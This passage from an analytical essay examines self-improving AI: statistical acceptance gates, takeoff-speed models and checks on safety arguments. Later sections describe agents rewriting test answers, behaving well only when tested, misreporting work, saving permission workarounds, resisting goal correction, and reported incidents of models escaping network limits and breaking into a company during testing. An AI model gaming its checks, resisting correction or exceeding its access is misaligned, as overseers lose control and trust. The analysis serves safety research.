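The candidate has an even chance of passing when that threshold equals the true difference of 0.02. This gives n = (1.645 × 0.707/0.02)², or about 3,400 runs of each version. With the error budget, the threshold rises with each decision.

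| Test | Allowed error | Runs of each version for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test | 5% | 3,400 |
| 1st decision with the budget | 2.5% | 4,800 |
| 10th decision | 0.045% | 13,700 |
| 100th decision | 0.0005% | 24,400 |
| 1,000th decision | 0.000005% | 35,400 |

A test with an even chance of detecting these improvements still misses half of them. To detect them 80% of the time, an ordinary test at the 5% significance level needs about 7,700 runs of each version, and the test at the tenth decision needs 21,600.

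The number of runs a test needs depends more on the size of the gain than on the number of decisions. Detecting a one-point gain takes about four times as many runs as detecting a two-point gain. As a system approaches a ceiling, its gains must eventually shrink, so it needs larger and larger tests. Each tenfold increase in the number of decisions adds only about 11,000 runs to the test for a two-point gain.

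Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of runs a gate needs. Suppose the versions get different results on only 10% of tasks: the candidate alone passes 6%, and the current version alone passes 4%. The gate needs about 670 tasks for an even chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level, and about 2,700 at the tenth decision. If the designer knows in advance that there will be only 100 decisions, they can also split the budget equally, giving each decision 0.05%. With independent runs, every test then needs about 13,500 runs of each version, compared with 24,400 for the hundredth test in the table.

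If the gate can't run larger tests, it misses more improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulated settings, a candidate that won 55% of comparisons had a 28.7% chance of passing an ordinary 5% test with at most 512 comparisons. Under the stricter error limit for the tenth decision, its chance was 4.6%. A better test could help, but no test with the same error limit and number of comparisons could raise that chance above 14.6%.

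Wu and colleagues prove that in this kind of setting, if the number of comparisons per test has a fixed maximum, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite, so with probability 1 the system eventually stops adopting changes. Such a system can meet the hard guarantee for the changes it adopts and still fail the stronger reading of the soft guarantee, which requires that it eventually reach a higher value. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the last acceptance happens, and it doesn't apply if the tests can keep growing.

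Aiming for the soft guarantee changes the requirement from > to ≥, which makes testing almost no easier. With noisy results, a gate can't distinguish a tie from a very small loss. A gate with at most a 5% chance of accepting any candidate that is worse, however slightly, also has at most about a 5% chance of accepting an exact tie.

A gate that tolerated small losses could accept more candidates, but the losses can add up. If each acceptance could lower the pass rate by half a point, 20 acceptances could lower it by ten points. Researchers studying updates to medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

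The details of an acceptance rule can also limit how much an agent can improve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that requires a sufficient gain on tasks the agent used to fail and limits how much results can change on tasks it used to pass. The rule treats the full allowed change as a possible loss.

Suppose an agent passes 96% of tasks, and the rule allows an average change of five points on those tasks. The possible loss is 0.96 × 5, or 4.8 points, but the agent can gain at most four points by fixing all its failures. The rule therefore can't accept any candidate, even one that would pass every task. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can accept improvements beyond this limit, although smaller gains can still take more testing to prove.

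### Why everything the system can become matters

Testing each candidate on fresh tasks may require more data than a designer has. Reusing one test set requires less data, but the system can then gradually fit itself to that set's answers. Suppose the 100 puzzles have yes-or-no answers, and the program can turn itself into any table of answers. It can correct one entry at a time until it scores 100, and still do no better than guessing on new puzzles.

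*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses this problem using the capacity of a set of prediction rules. Its main measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For instance, a learner that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree up to nine can reproduce any yes-or-no labels on ten different points, even random ones. A perfect score on those ten points is therefore no evidence that the learner has found a real pattern.

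If this learner can keep raising the degree, each new version may fit the available data at least as well as the last, while its capacity grows without limit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that learning can be guaranteed in general if and only if the combined capacity of everything the system can turn itself into is finite. The guarantee is that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from.

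A limit on capacity has to apply to the whole set of versions a system can reach, not just to each version separately. One fixed table of answers has a capacity of zero, because it can label any set of examples in only one way. But the set of all possible tables has unlimited capacity, and so does a system that can move from any table to any other. Changing only the training procedure doesn't increase the capacity of the reachable set, whereas adding memory or new tools can.

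The program's capacity determines how much data is needed. Suppose the puzzle program has 100 bits that it can edit freely, which gives 2^100 possible versions. By a standard statistical bound, about 91,000 random puzzles are enough for a 95% chance that every version's measured score is within two percentage points of its true value. Each further editable bit adds about 870 puzzles, so one megabyte of freely editable code would take about seven billion. If the code can grow without limit, this method gives no finite number.

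Wang, Dorchen and Jin use this idea in an acceptance rule with two requirements:

1. The designer chooses a set of prediction rules with limited capacity before seeing the test data. The gate rejects any change that would let the system go outside that set.
2. The candidate's measured error must be lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for anything in the set, and τ is the minimum gain.

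The rule needs 2ε because chance can shift both scores by up to ε. Suppose ε is two percentage points and τ is one, so the measured error must fall by at least five points. Even if the current version is two points better than it looked and the candidate is two points worse, the candidate's true error is still at least one point lower.

Because ε covers every allowed version at once, the system can reuse the same test data for any number of decisions without dividing an error budget among them. With high probability, every adopted change gives at least the minimum gain. Because the total gain has a ceiling, the system can adopt only a limited number of changes.

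The rule still misses improvements. With the same values of ε and τ, it rejects any change whose true gain is below one point, and it is guaranteed to accept an allowed change only if the true gain is at least nine points. Between those gains, the result depends on the sample. A larger set of possible versions would include more improvements, but it would also increase ε unless the designer added more test data.

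The proofs assume that the test examples are independent and that their distribution doesn't change. They also require that the gate stay fixed or that any change to it preserve the capacity limit. Their guarantees are worst-case, and large neural networks often perform well on new data even when these bounds don't guarantee it. A system that exceeds the limit therefore loses the guarantee but may still perform well. Wang, Dorchen and Jin leave open how to calculate a useful limit for an agent that changes its code, memory and tools together, since changes that are harmless separately can have unlimited capacity in combination.

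## Whether either guarantee implies a fast takeoff

How fast a system improves depends on how much V rises in each cycle, from one adopted modification to the next, and on how long the cycle takes. Neither definition fixes either quantity, so a hard self-improver need not take off fast, even with a perfect gate, and a system with only the soft guarantee still could.

### Gain per cycle and time per cycle

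Suppose three hard self-improvers start with V at 1 and raise it by 10% in every cycle. The first cycle takes 30 days for each system, but later cycles differ in length. The table shows how long each system takes to reach the same values of V.

| Cycles completed | V | Every cycle takes 30 days | Each cycle is 10% shorter | Each cycle is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 300 days | 195 days | 84 years |
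| 25 | 10.8 | 750 days | 278 days | 2.8 million years |
| 50 | 117 | 1,500 days | 298 days | 92 trillion years |

With fixed cycles, V grows exponentially and doubles about every 218 days.

If each cycle is 10% shorter than the last, the cycles last 30 days, 27 days, 24.3 days and so on, which add up to 300 days. Infinitely many cycles fit into that time, so V passes every level before day 300. No real system could keep this up, since the 100th cycle would last only 76 seconds and later ones would be even shorter.

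When each cycle is twice as long as the last, each doubling of V takes about 150 times the elapsed time. A system that reached some level after ten years would reach twice that level after about 1,500 years.

All three systems meet the hard definition and also have a minimum gain, which the definition doesn't require. Hard self-improvement is therefore compatible with a takeoff that takes a year and with one that effectively never happens.

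A soft self-improver can be faster than any of these hard ones for most of the first 300 days. Suppose it tries one change a day, which has a 10% chance of doubling V and otherwise leaves V unchanged. It isn't guaranteed to improve by any particular day, and it has about a 4% chance of making no progress in its first 30 days. But over 300 days it doubles V 30 times on average, and it has about a 98% chance of at least 20 doublings, which would multiply V by at least a million. The hard system with fixed cycles reaches a V of only 2.6 in the same time. A soft system might therefore take off fast, but without a deadline nobody can promise that it will.

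### The classic positions

In 1965, I. J. Good came close to inferring a fast takeoff from hard self-improvement. He concluded that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

His premises support the claim that each machine could have a better successor, but they don't establish how much better it would be or how long it would take to build. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process depends on something that AI can't speed up.

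The proportionality thesis fills part of this gap. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer might design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. That would justify the table's 10% gains, but any of the three columns could still apply, because the thesis doesn't specify how long each design takes.

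The thesis also requires a scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrates the problem with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo points but exponential in those odds, and both are natural scales.

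Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a slow takeoff is unlikely. According to the LessWrong entry on recursive self-improvement, he thought the process "should either flatline or blow up", because only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. He expected one improvement to lead to others, and thought a system might also come across a run of easy problems, or be able to use spare computing hardware as soon as its software improved.

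This argument is partly right, as a simple model shows. Suppose V rises at a rate proportional to V^k. If k is 1, growth is exponential. If k is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as V rises. If k is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and V becomes infinite in a finite time. The table assumes V starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a month.

| k | V reaches 10 | V reaches 1,000 | V becomes infinite |
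|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 years | 51 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 2.2 years | 8.3 years | Never |
| 1 | 1.9 years | 5.8 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | After 8.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | After 1.7 years |

Steady exponential growth requires k to be exactly 1, which economists call a "knife-edge" case. But a thousandfold rise takes only twice as long at 0.9 as at 1.1, and the curves diverge completely only if they continue forever. When k is below 1, V still grows without limit. At 0.5 the takeoff lasts decades, and a takeoff that slow doesn't require a precise value of k. For progress to stop altogether, returns would have to diminish faster than in this model, for example because V has a ceiling.

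The economist Robin Hanson expects improvements to accumulate gradually, without a sharp change, according to the same entry. A hard self-improver with small, widely spaced gains would fit his view, and a soft one with rare but enormous gains could fit Yudkowsky's. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about the size and timing of gains, which neither guarantee determines. Even small gains can add up quickly if they are frequent. For example, gains of 1% an hour would double V in under three days.

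### Why the length of a cycle matters

The V^k model treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a laboratory has to train, test and deploy a new system before that system can help build another. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether V can become infinite at a finite time, which he calls singular growth.

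Suppose V starts at 1 and rises at a rate of V² per 30 days. In the continuous model, V becomes infinite on day 30. If the system instead improves in 30-day steps, each step adds V² to V. V is then 2 on day 30, followed by 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million on day 150. V grows much faster than exponentially but is finite on every date.

Ord proves that singular growth in such a system requires two conditions, and that together they are sufficient:

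1. Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time.
2. V grows without limit as the number of cycles increases.

V can become infinite within a given period only if infinitely many cycles fit into that period and V has no limit. When both conditions hold, V passes every level before the infinite series of cycles ends. If the cycles shorten too slowly, only finitely many fit, and their finite gains have a finite total, however large each gain is.

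Singular growth doesn't follow just because the cycle time approaches zero. Suppose the nth cycle lasts 30/n days, so the cycles last 30 days, 15 days, 10 days, 7.5 days and so on. These add up to infinity, so no finite period contains infinitely many cycles. But 12,366 of them fit into the first 300 days, and if each cycle raises V by 10%, V would have more than 500 digits by then. Ruling out singular growth therefore doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff.

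Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which cycles shorten quickly enough. AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on those computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. In reality, each doubling has needed more research than the last, and physical limits constrain how fast a computer can run and how quickly a factory can produce new chips.

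Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, take seconds, but he expects their gains to run out if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and designing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

Suppose that no cycle can take less than a day in the earlier system, where each cycle takes 10% less time than the one before. The system reaches that minimum after 33 cycles, around day 291, when V is about 23. V then grows by 10% a day, reaching about 55 on day 300, when it would otherwise have become infinite, and about 27,000 at the end of the first year. The minimum cycle time prevents singular growth but still allows a fast takeoff.

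Ord suggests that a real intelligence explosion might go through similar phases. Growth would be exponential at the pace of human researchers, then faster than exponential as cycles shortened, then exponential again at the pace of machines, before leveling off near some ceiling. He also warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

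Some measures of ability can become infinite without any explosion. Suppose V is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system learns to do a fixed set of tasks perfectly, V is infinite, but the system may be no better at anything else. Ord argues that the same could happen with the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a person.

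Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the length of a development cycle limits acceleration. He asks whether the effect of a small extra improvement grows or fades over later cycles. This depends on what he calls the reproduction number, the ratio of how much an improvement raises later research productivity to how much harder it makes further progress. If an improvement adds 3% to productivity but makes progress 2% harder, the number is 1.5, so the effect grows.

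Adding researchers or chips can't make this effect grow by more than a factor of 1.5 per cycle. With six-month cycles, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year. If this factor is below 1, each improvement's effect fades, but a laboratory can still progress quickly by buying more chips. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is not by itself evidence of self-amplifying improvement, and that self-amplification can begin too slowly to notice. Laboratories that learn from one another can also be self-amplifying as a group even if none would be alone.

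### Two arguments for limits

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that gains must shrink under a fixed ceiling, which is half of what they call a stationarity dichotomy. The other half covers an agent whose set of reachable changes keeps growing. If the set grows enough to keep every gain above some fixed positive amount, V rises without limit. Growth alone doesn't guarantee this, because the gains may still shrink.

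A coding agent can enlarge the set by improving its scaffold. For example, it might write and save a script that runs tests in isolation, which would let it check changes in later rounds that it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume an ultimate ceiling for a frozen language model, so the argument doesn't apply to a laboratory that trains a new model in each cycle.

Even where the ceiling exists, it limits how far the system can improve, not how fast. Suppose a system closes half of the remaining gap to its ceiling every day. Each day's gain is half the previous day's, but the system still closes 99.9% of the original gap in ten days, which is a fast takeoff if the ceiling is far above human ability.

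Running many copies of an agent may speed up this process without raising the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best answer from several agents can't exceed the best agent's own ceiling, though it may reach it sooner. Agents that vote on each answer can exceed that ceiling if they fail on different tasks. In a test with 30 agents built on one company's models, most of the agents failed on each of 23 of the 55 tasks, so a vote would have failed on those too.

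Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a limit on which yes-or-no problems a self-improving system can solve. Let A stand for everything the system can consult, such as a database or a teacher. A problem is solvable relative to A if some program that can consult A always reaches the right answer, however much time and memory it needs. Lu proves that self-revision never lets a system solve a problem that is not solvable relative to A, even if the system rewrites the code it uses to improve itself.

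An ordinary program that can consult A can store the whole self-modifying system as data, carry out each revision in turn, and run the resulting version. It therefore solves every problem that the self-modifying system solves. So no amount of self-revision lets the system decide, for every program that can consult A, whether that program will ever stop.

The theorem assumes that a computer can carry out every revision using only A. It covers systems that always stop and give exactly the right answer, so a system that is right most of the time needs a separate analysis. New information from outside counts as an addition to A and could make more problems solvable.

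Lu points out that the theorem doesn't limit the rate or extent of practical improvement. A system could store the answers to more and more questions to answer them faster, without leaving the class. If a slow search could eventually solve all 100 of the puzzle program's tasks, those tasks were in the class from the start, so the program could go from solving 60 to solving all 100 in a second without violating the theorem. Takeoff is largely about solving problems faster and more reliably, so the theorem's limit has little bearing on it.

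### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI development has already reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their main model, better AI helps researchers find more efficient training methods, which produce better AI.

Three quantities determine the strength of this loop. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if their product is greater than 1:

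return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of training efficiency on AI capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5. The remaining elasticity must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

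On these figures, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points nearly double its productivity. In the model, keeping efficiency growing at the same rate after it doubles takes twice the research effort, so the loop is roughly at the threshold where it can sustain itself.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

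The comparison is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all research by the same amount. Both reasons suggest that the true figure is below 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to be rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that training efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold each year, not threefold. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the estimated 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold rises instead if research effort is growing faster than they assume. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew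 a hundredfold in six months.

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing power to almost nothing would at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. A shortage of chips for experiments, a lack of good training data or opposition to new data centres could also slow progress.

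The gains might also come mostly in tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. AI could then become much better at improving training methods while improving much more slowly at other work.

Ord's result is another reason for caution about the threshold. An elasticity above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but it can't show that the growth will be singular, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. If V grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the next and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would never become infinite in finite time.

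In a note published by METR, two of the researchers behind the economic model say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming.

### What the laboratories report

Figures from AI laboratories describe rates of progress or the share of work that AI does, which isn't enough to establish either guarantee. Suppose successive versions of a system score 60, 70, 65 and 80. The average gain is almost seven points per version, but the fall from 70 to 65 violates both guarantees. A system that scored 60, 61, 62 and 63 would improve with every version, but much more slowly. Even that record wouldn't guarantee that the next version would be better. A laboratory would also need to report on every version it adopted, which published averages usually don't do.

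Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also found that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Research may not speed up by as much, since researchers may still have to wait for experiments or decide which ones to run.

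Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison comes closer to measuring whether AI is getting better at improving AI, but it doesn't show how much faster the next model arrived.

In November 2026, METR published a more direct estimate of Anthropic's pace. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that the assessment took 11 weeks and drew on interviews, confidential research and results from unreleased models. METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not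 the cause.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it added about 72% to the earlier pace, which is less than a doubling. The estimate is also uncertain. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure properly.

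A pace that has nearly doubled may stay at its new level, rise further or fall back. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next year, according to Știrile ProTV. But it found that AI couldn't yet make extremely important contributions to the main stages of training without human help.

OpenAI's figures show rapid but uneven progress towards that kind of autonomy. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a company report of 18 November 2026, which estimated how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the increase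 may not reflect better models.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Without help, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of assignments to launch them and 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. If people still have to do the remaining work, it could limit how much the agents shorten a development cycle.

Researchers working on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had an idea that began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

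## Checking a safety argument that rests on self-improvement

Some arguments that AI will stay safe as it improves itself rest on the soft or hard guarantee. Six questions help show whether the guarantee supports that conclusion.

### Six questions

1. What is V? An argument fails if "better" changes its meaning along the way, for example from a higher test score in the premises to a safer system in the conclusion.
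2. Which modifications count? A guarantee about adopted code changes doesn't cover the notes an agent saves or the candidates it runs only to test them. The sign of failure is a change that can affect behaviour without passing through the gate.
3. Is the guarantee proved, statistical or merely observed? An argument fails if its conclusion is stronger than its evidence. Even if each new version had a 14% chance of being worse than the last, 20 versions in a row would avoid a regression about 5% of the time.
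4. Can the system alter the gate or the measure? An argument fails if it shows that the gate works today but doesn't explain what will protect it once the system has new abilities or new access.
5. What bounds the waiting time? A safety argument may need a longest wait, so that a repair arrives by some date, or a shortest one, so that nothing changes before the safeguards are ready. It fails if it needs either and relies only on ≥ or >.
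6. Is the safety property part of V? An argument fails if the gate would adopt a version that is more capable but less safe.

One failure is enough to break the argument, though its conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

### Capability can rise while honesty falls

Suppose the designer of the puzzle program also gives it 100 impossible puzzles. Its honesty score is the number of these for which it reports finding no answer. An edit that makes the program guess whenever it is stuck can raise its puzzle score, because some guesses are right, but it also makes the program give answers to impossible puzzles.

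The table shows five edits under two gates. The puzzle gate adopts any edit that raises the puzzle score. The joint gate adopts an edit only if neither score falls. For simplicity, each edit has the same effect on every version.

| Edit | Effect on puzzles and honesty | Puzzle gate: puzzles | Puzzle gate: honesty | Joint gate: puzzles | Joint gate: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 60 | 95 | 60 | 95 |
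| 1 | +4, −3 | 64 | 92 | 60 | 95 |
| 2 | +3, 0 | 67 | 92 | 63 | 95 |
| 3 | +5, −8 | 72 | 84 | 63 | 95 |
| 4 | +2, 0 | 74 | 84 | 65 | 95 |
| 5 | +6, −9 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 95 |

With the puzzle gate, the program is a hard self-improver on puzzles, but its honesty score falls by 20 points. The joint gate gives a soft guarantee on each score and prevents that loss, but the program solves only 5 more puzzles instead of 20. The program may be able to recover some of the missing gain. If edit 5 combines a faster search with a rule to guess when stuck, the proposer could submit only the faster search.

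A fixed floor is less strict because it allows some loss of honesty, though it limits the total. If the gate requires an honesty score of at least 90, it adopts edits 1, 2 and 4, and the program ends with 69 puzzles and an honesty score of 92.

Summing the two scores into a single V gives the same result here, but it would also accept a version that solved 30 more puzzles and lost 29 points of honesty. So including safety in V doesn't protect it if gains elsewhere can offset a loss.

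Noisy tests increase the number of missed improvements. When an edit leaves honesty unchanged, the measured score on a fresh sample of questions is about as likely to fall slightly as to rise slightly. A gate that rejects every measured fall would discard about half of these edits. With ten independent safety tests, it would keep only about one in 1,000 edits that leave all ten measured properties unchanged. Allowing small falls avoids this, and comparing each version with the original as well as its parent limits how far the losses can add up.

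### How later versions inherit a fault

An unsafe change can do more damage in a self-improving system because later versions may inherit it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* compares two coding agents that find a way round a permission check. One produces an unsafe response but keeps no trace of it, while the other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task, and uses the skill again later. A model trained on records of the second agent's work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the saved skill would not remove the shortcut from the model.

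Selection can make such shortcuts more common. Suppose 1% of candidate skills contain an unsafe shortcut. If the gate accepts these skills as often as others, there is about an 18% chance that the first 20 skills it adopts include at least one of them. If the shortcuts raise the task score, so that the gate accepts these skills five times as often, the chance is about 63%.

This can happen with a gate that never changes, if it rewards finished tasks and ignores broken permissions. The survey calls this "selection distortion" and calls changes in the criteria themselves "evaluator drift". If a system revises its evaluator using outputs that the evaluator accepted earlier, the evaluator's blind spots may get worse with each round. The survey suggests including security checks in the selection step, so that a high task score can't compensate for a broken permission.

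Experiments support parts of this account. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or its protection of private data, and a model can pass a trait to another model trained on its generated data, even if the data never mentions that trait. The survey acknowledges that many of the safety studies it cites do not necessarily show risks accumulating over rounds of self-improvement. Descendants might also share a fault because they use the same language model, not because one passed it to another. To tell which happened, researchers need to record where each change came from and test the descendants separately.

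### Preserving a goal preserves its mistakes

A gate can also keep a system from changing its goal, which is useful only if the goal was right to begin with. Schmidhuber specifies that a Gödel machine judges a new utility function by its current one.

Suppose a designer wants a machine to solve puzzles but mistakenly gives it the goal of claiming to have solved them. With its current software, it will claim 9,000 solutions over its life, 6,000 of them correct. A rewrite that corrected the goal would lead to 8,000 claims, all correct. The designer would prefer the rewrite, but the machine compares 8,000 claims with 9,000 and keeps its old goal. A machine that had started with the right goal would reject the opposite change, because it would also judge the change by its current goal. Overcoming the Löbian obstacle would not help, because the proofs would still use whatever goal the designer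 wrote.

People who noticed the mistake would have to correct it from outside. The correction would also count as a loss under the machine's utility function, so the machine may have a reason to prevent it unless that function assigns value to accepting corrections.

The Gödel machine has some protection against gradual drift because its comparison includes later rewrites. If a small change of goal now would lead to a large one later, the later loss counts against the small change. A gate that evaluates only the next rewrite lacks this protection. If each new goal leads to the same decision as the previous one in 99% of cases, and later changes never restore earlier decisions, the hundredth successor may agree with the original in only about 37% of cases.

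A weaker hope is that a system's successive goals will converge, so that after many rewrites each is almost the same as the last. This might happen if the original goal includes an instruction to improve the goal while keeping to its spirit, and every improved goal contains the same instruction. The mathematics behind this idea is only a sketch.

Even if a system's goal settles as the system improves itself, it may settle far from where it started. If the goal changes by 10 units on some scale of difference, then by 5, 2.5 and so on, it may end up 20 units from where it began. A late version could correctly predict that its successors will share its goals, even though the people who wrote the first version would no longer recognise those goals. Shrinking changes also don't guarantee that the goal will settle, just as shrinking gains don't guarantee a ceiling.

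### Tampering with the gate

A Gödel machine can rewrite its own proof searcher, but the first rewrite must pass the original check. The hardware prevents rewrites from changing some memory, such as the clock. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, only inputs from outside can change the bits that record reward. The machine can't write to those bits directly, but it might be able to take control of whatever sends the reward signals. If u counts those signals, a proof that taking control would bring more of them would justify a rewrite that does so.

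Gates that use tests can be subverted in more ways. An agent can change the answers if it can write to the test files, and even without that access it may learn to recognise a test and behave better during it. If the gate relies on an agent's own account of its work, the agent can give a false one. None of these methods requires changing the gate's code, so checking that the code is intact would miss them. A designer has to list everything the decision depends on, including the tasks, scores, logs and the people who read them, and identify which of these the system can influence.

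### "It never gets worse, so it can't become less safe"

Even in the most convincing case for this argument, where V is the true expected value of everything people care about, the system can become less safe while V rises. Any harm lowers V, so a perfect gate rejects a version whose extra harms outweigh its extra benefits, but it accepts extra harm when the benefits are large enough. The conclusion requires a separate rule that safety must not fall.

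Even a separate rule may not be enough, because danger depends on what a system can do as well as how it tends to behave. Suppose every version exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000. If a new version does 100 times as many tasks, it will cause about 100 times as many incidents. If it is also more capable, each incident may do more damage.

People may also become less able to supervise the system. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system, one that follows human intentions, could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. A safety measure that covers only the model's behaviour would miss both problems.

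### "A long plateau gives warning"

Suppose a system has gone 1,000 days without improving. People have had years to study the current version and build safeguards, and a jump in V would be easy to notice. But a safety argument usually depends on warning before the jump, and neither guarantee sets a minimum time between improvements. If the chance of an improvement is one in 1,000 each day, a developer who starts a 30-day safety project on day 1,000 has about a 3% chance of seeing an improvement before the project is finished. The long plateau doesn't change that chance, and the jump could be any size.

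V may also stay flat while tied edits build up towards a later gain, or because the system already has the maximum score on the test. Developers can look for earlier signs, such as partial success on harder tasks, but these may not appear.

The value of a warning depends on how fast people can act on it. On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training exploited a flaw in the network settings to reach a public chatbot, although it was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A program that tries one edit a minute would make about 150 attempts in that time.

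OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system shortens the response time but not the time it takes to notice a problem. A developer who needs a guaranteed warning can build a delay into the gate, for instance by isolating each new version for 30 days before allowing it to write its successor.

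### "A verified gate makes self-improvement safe"

This argument works like a mathematical induction. The first version meets a safety specification, and the gate adopts a candidate only if the candidate also meets it. Somebody has proved that the gate's code is correct, and the system can't alter that code. Every later version therefore meets the specification too. The reasoning is valid, and such a gate would be valuable because people would have to examine one specification instead of every future version.

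The premises are harder to secure. A specification may leave out an important kind of harm, and changes such as saved notes may bypass the gate. The impossibility theorem implies that a gate that never accepts a bad candidate must also reject some good ones, unless it checks something narrower than everything a program might do. If the gate rejects too many good candidates, its owners may be tempted to loosen it.

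A gate that only decides whether to adopt a system also can't prevent harm during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the recent incidents with rogue agents have come largely from internal evaluations, not from customers using OpenAI's models. Rejecting the agents afterwards would not have undone the break-in. The safety argument therefore also needs the premise that the system can't do harm from the environment where the gate tests it.

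### What OpenAI thinks a training gate should require

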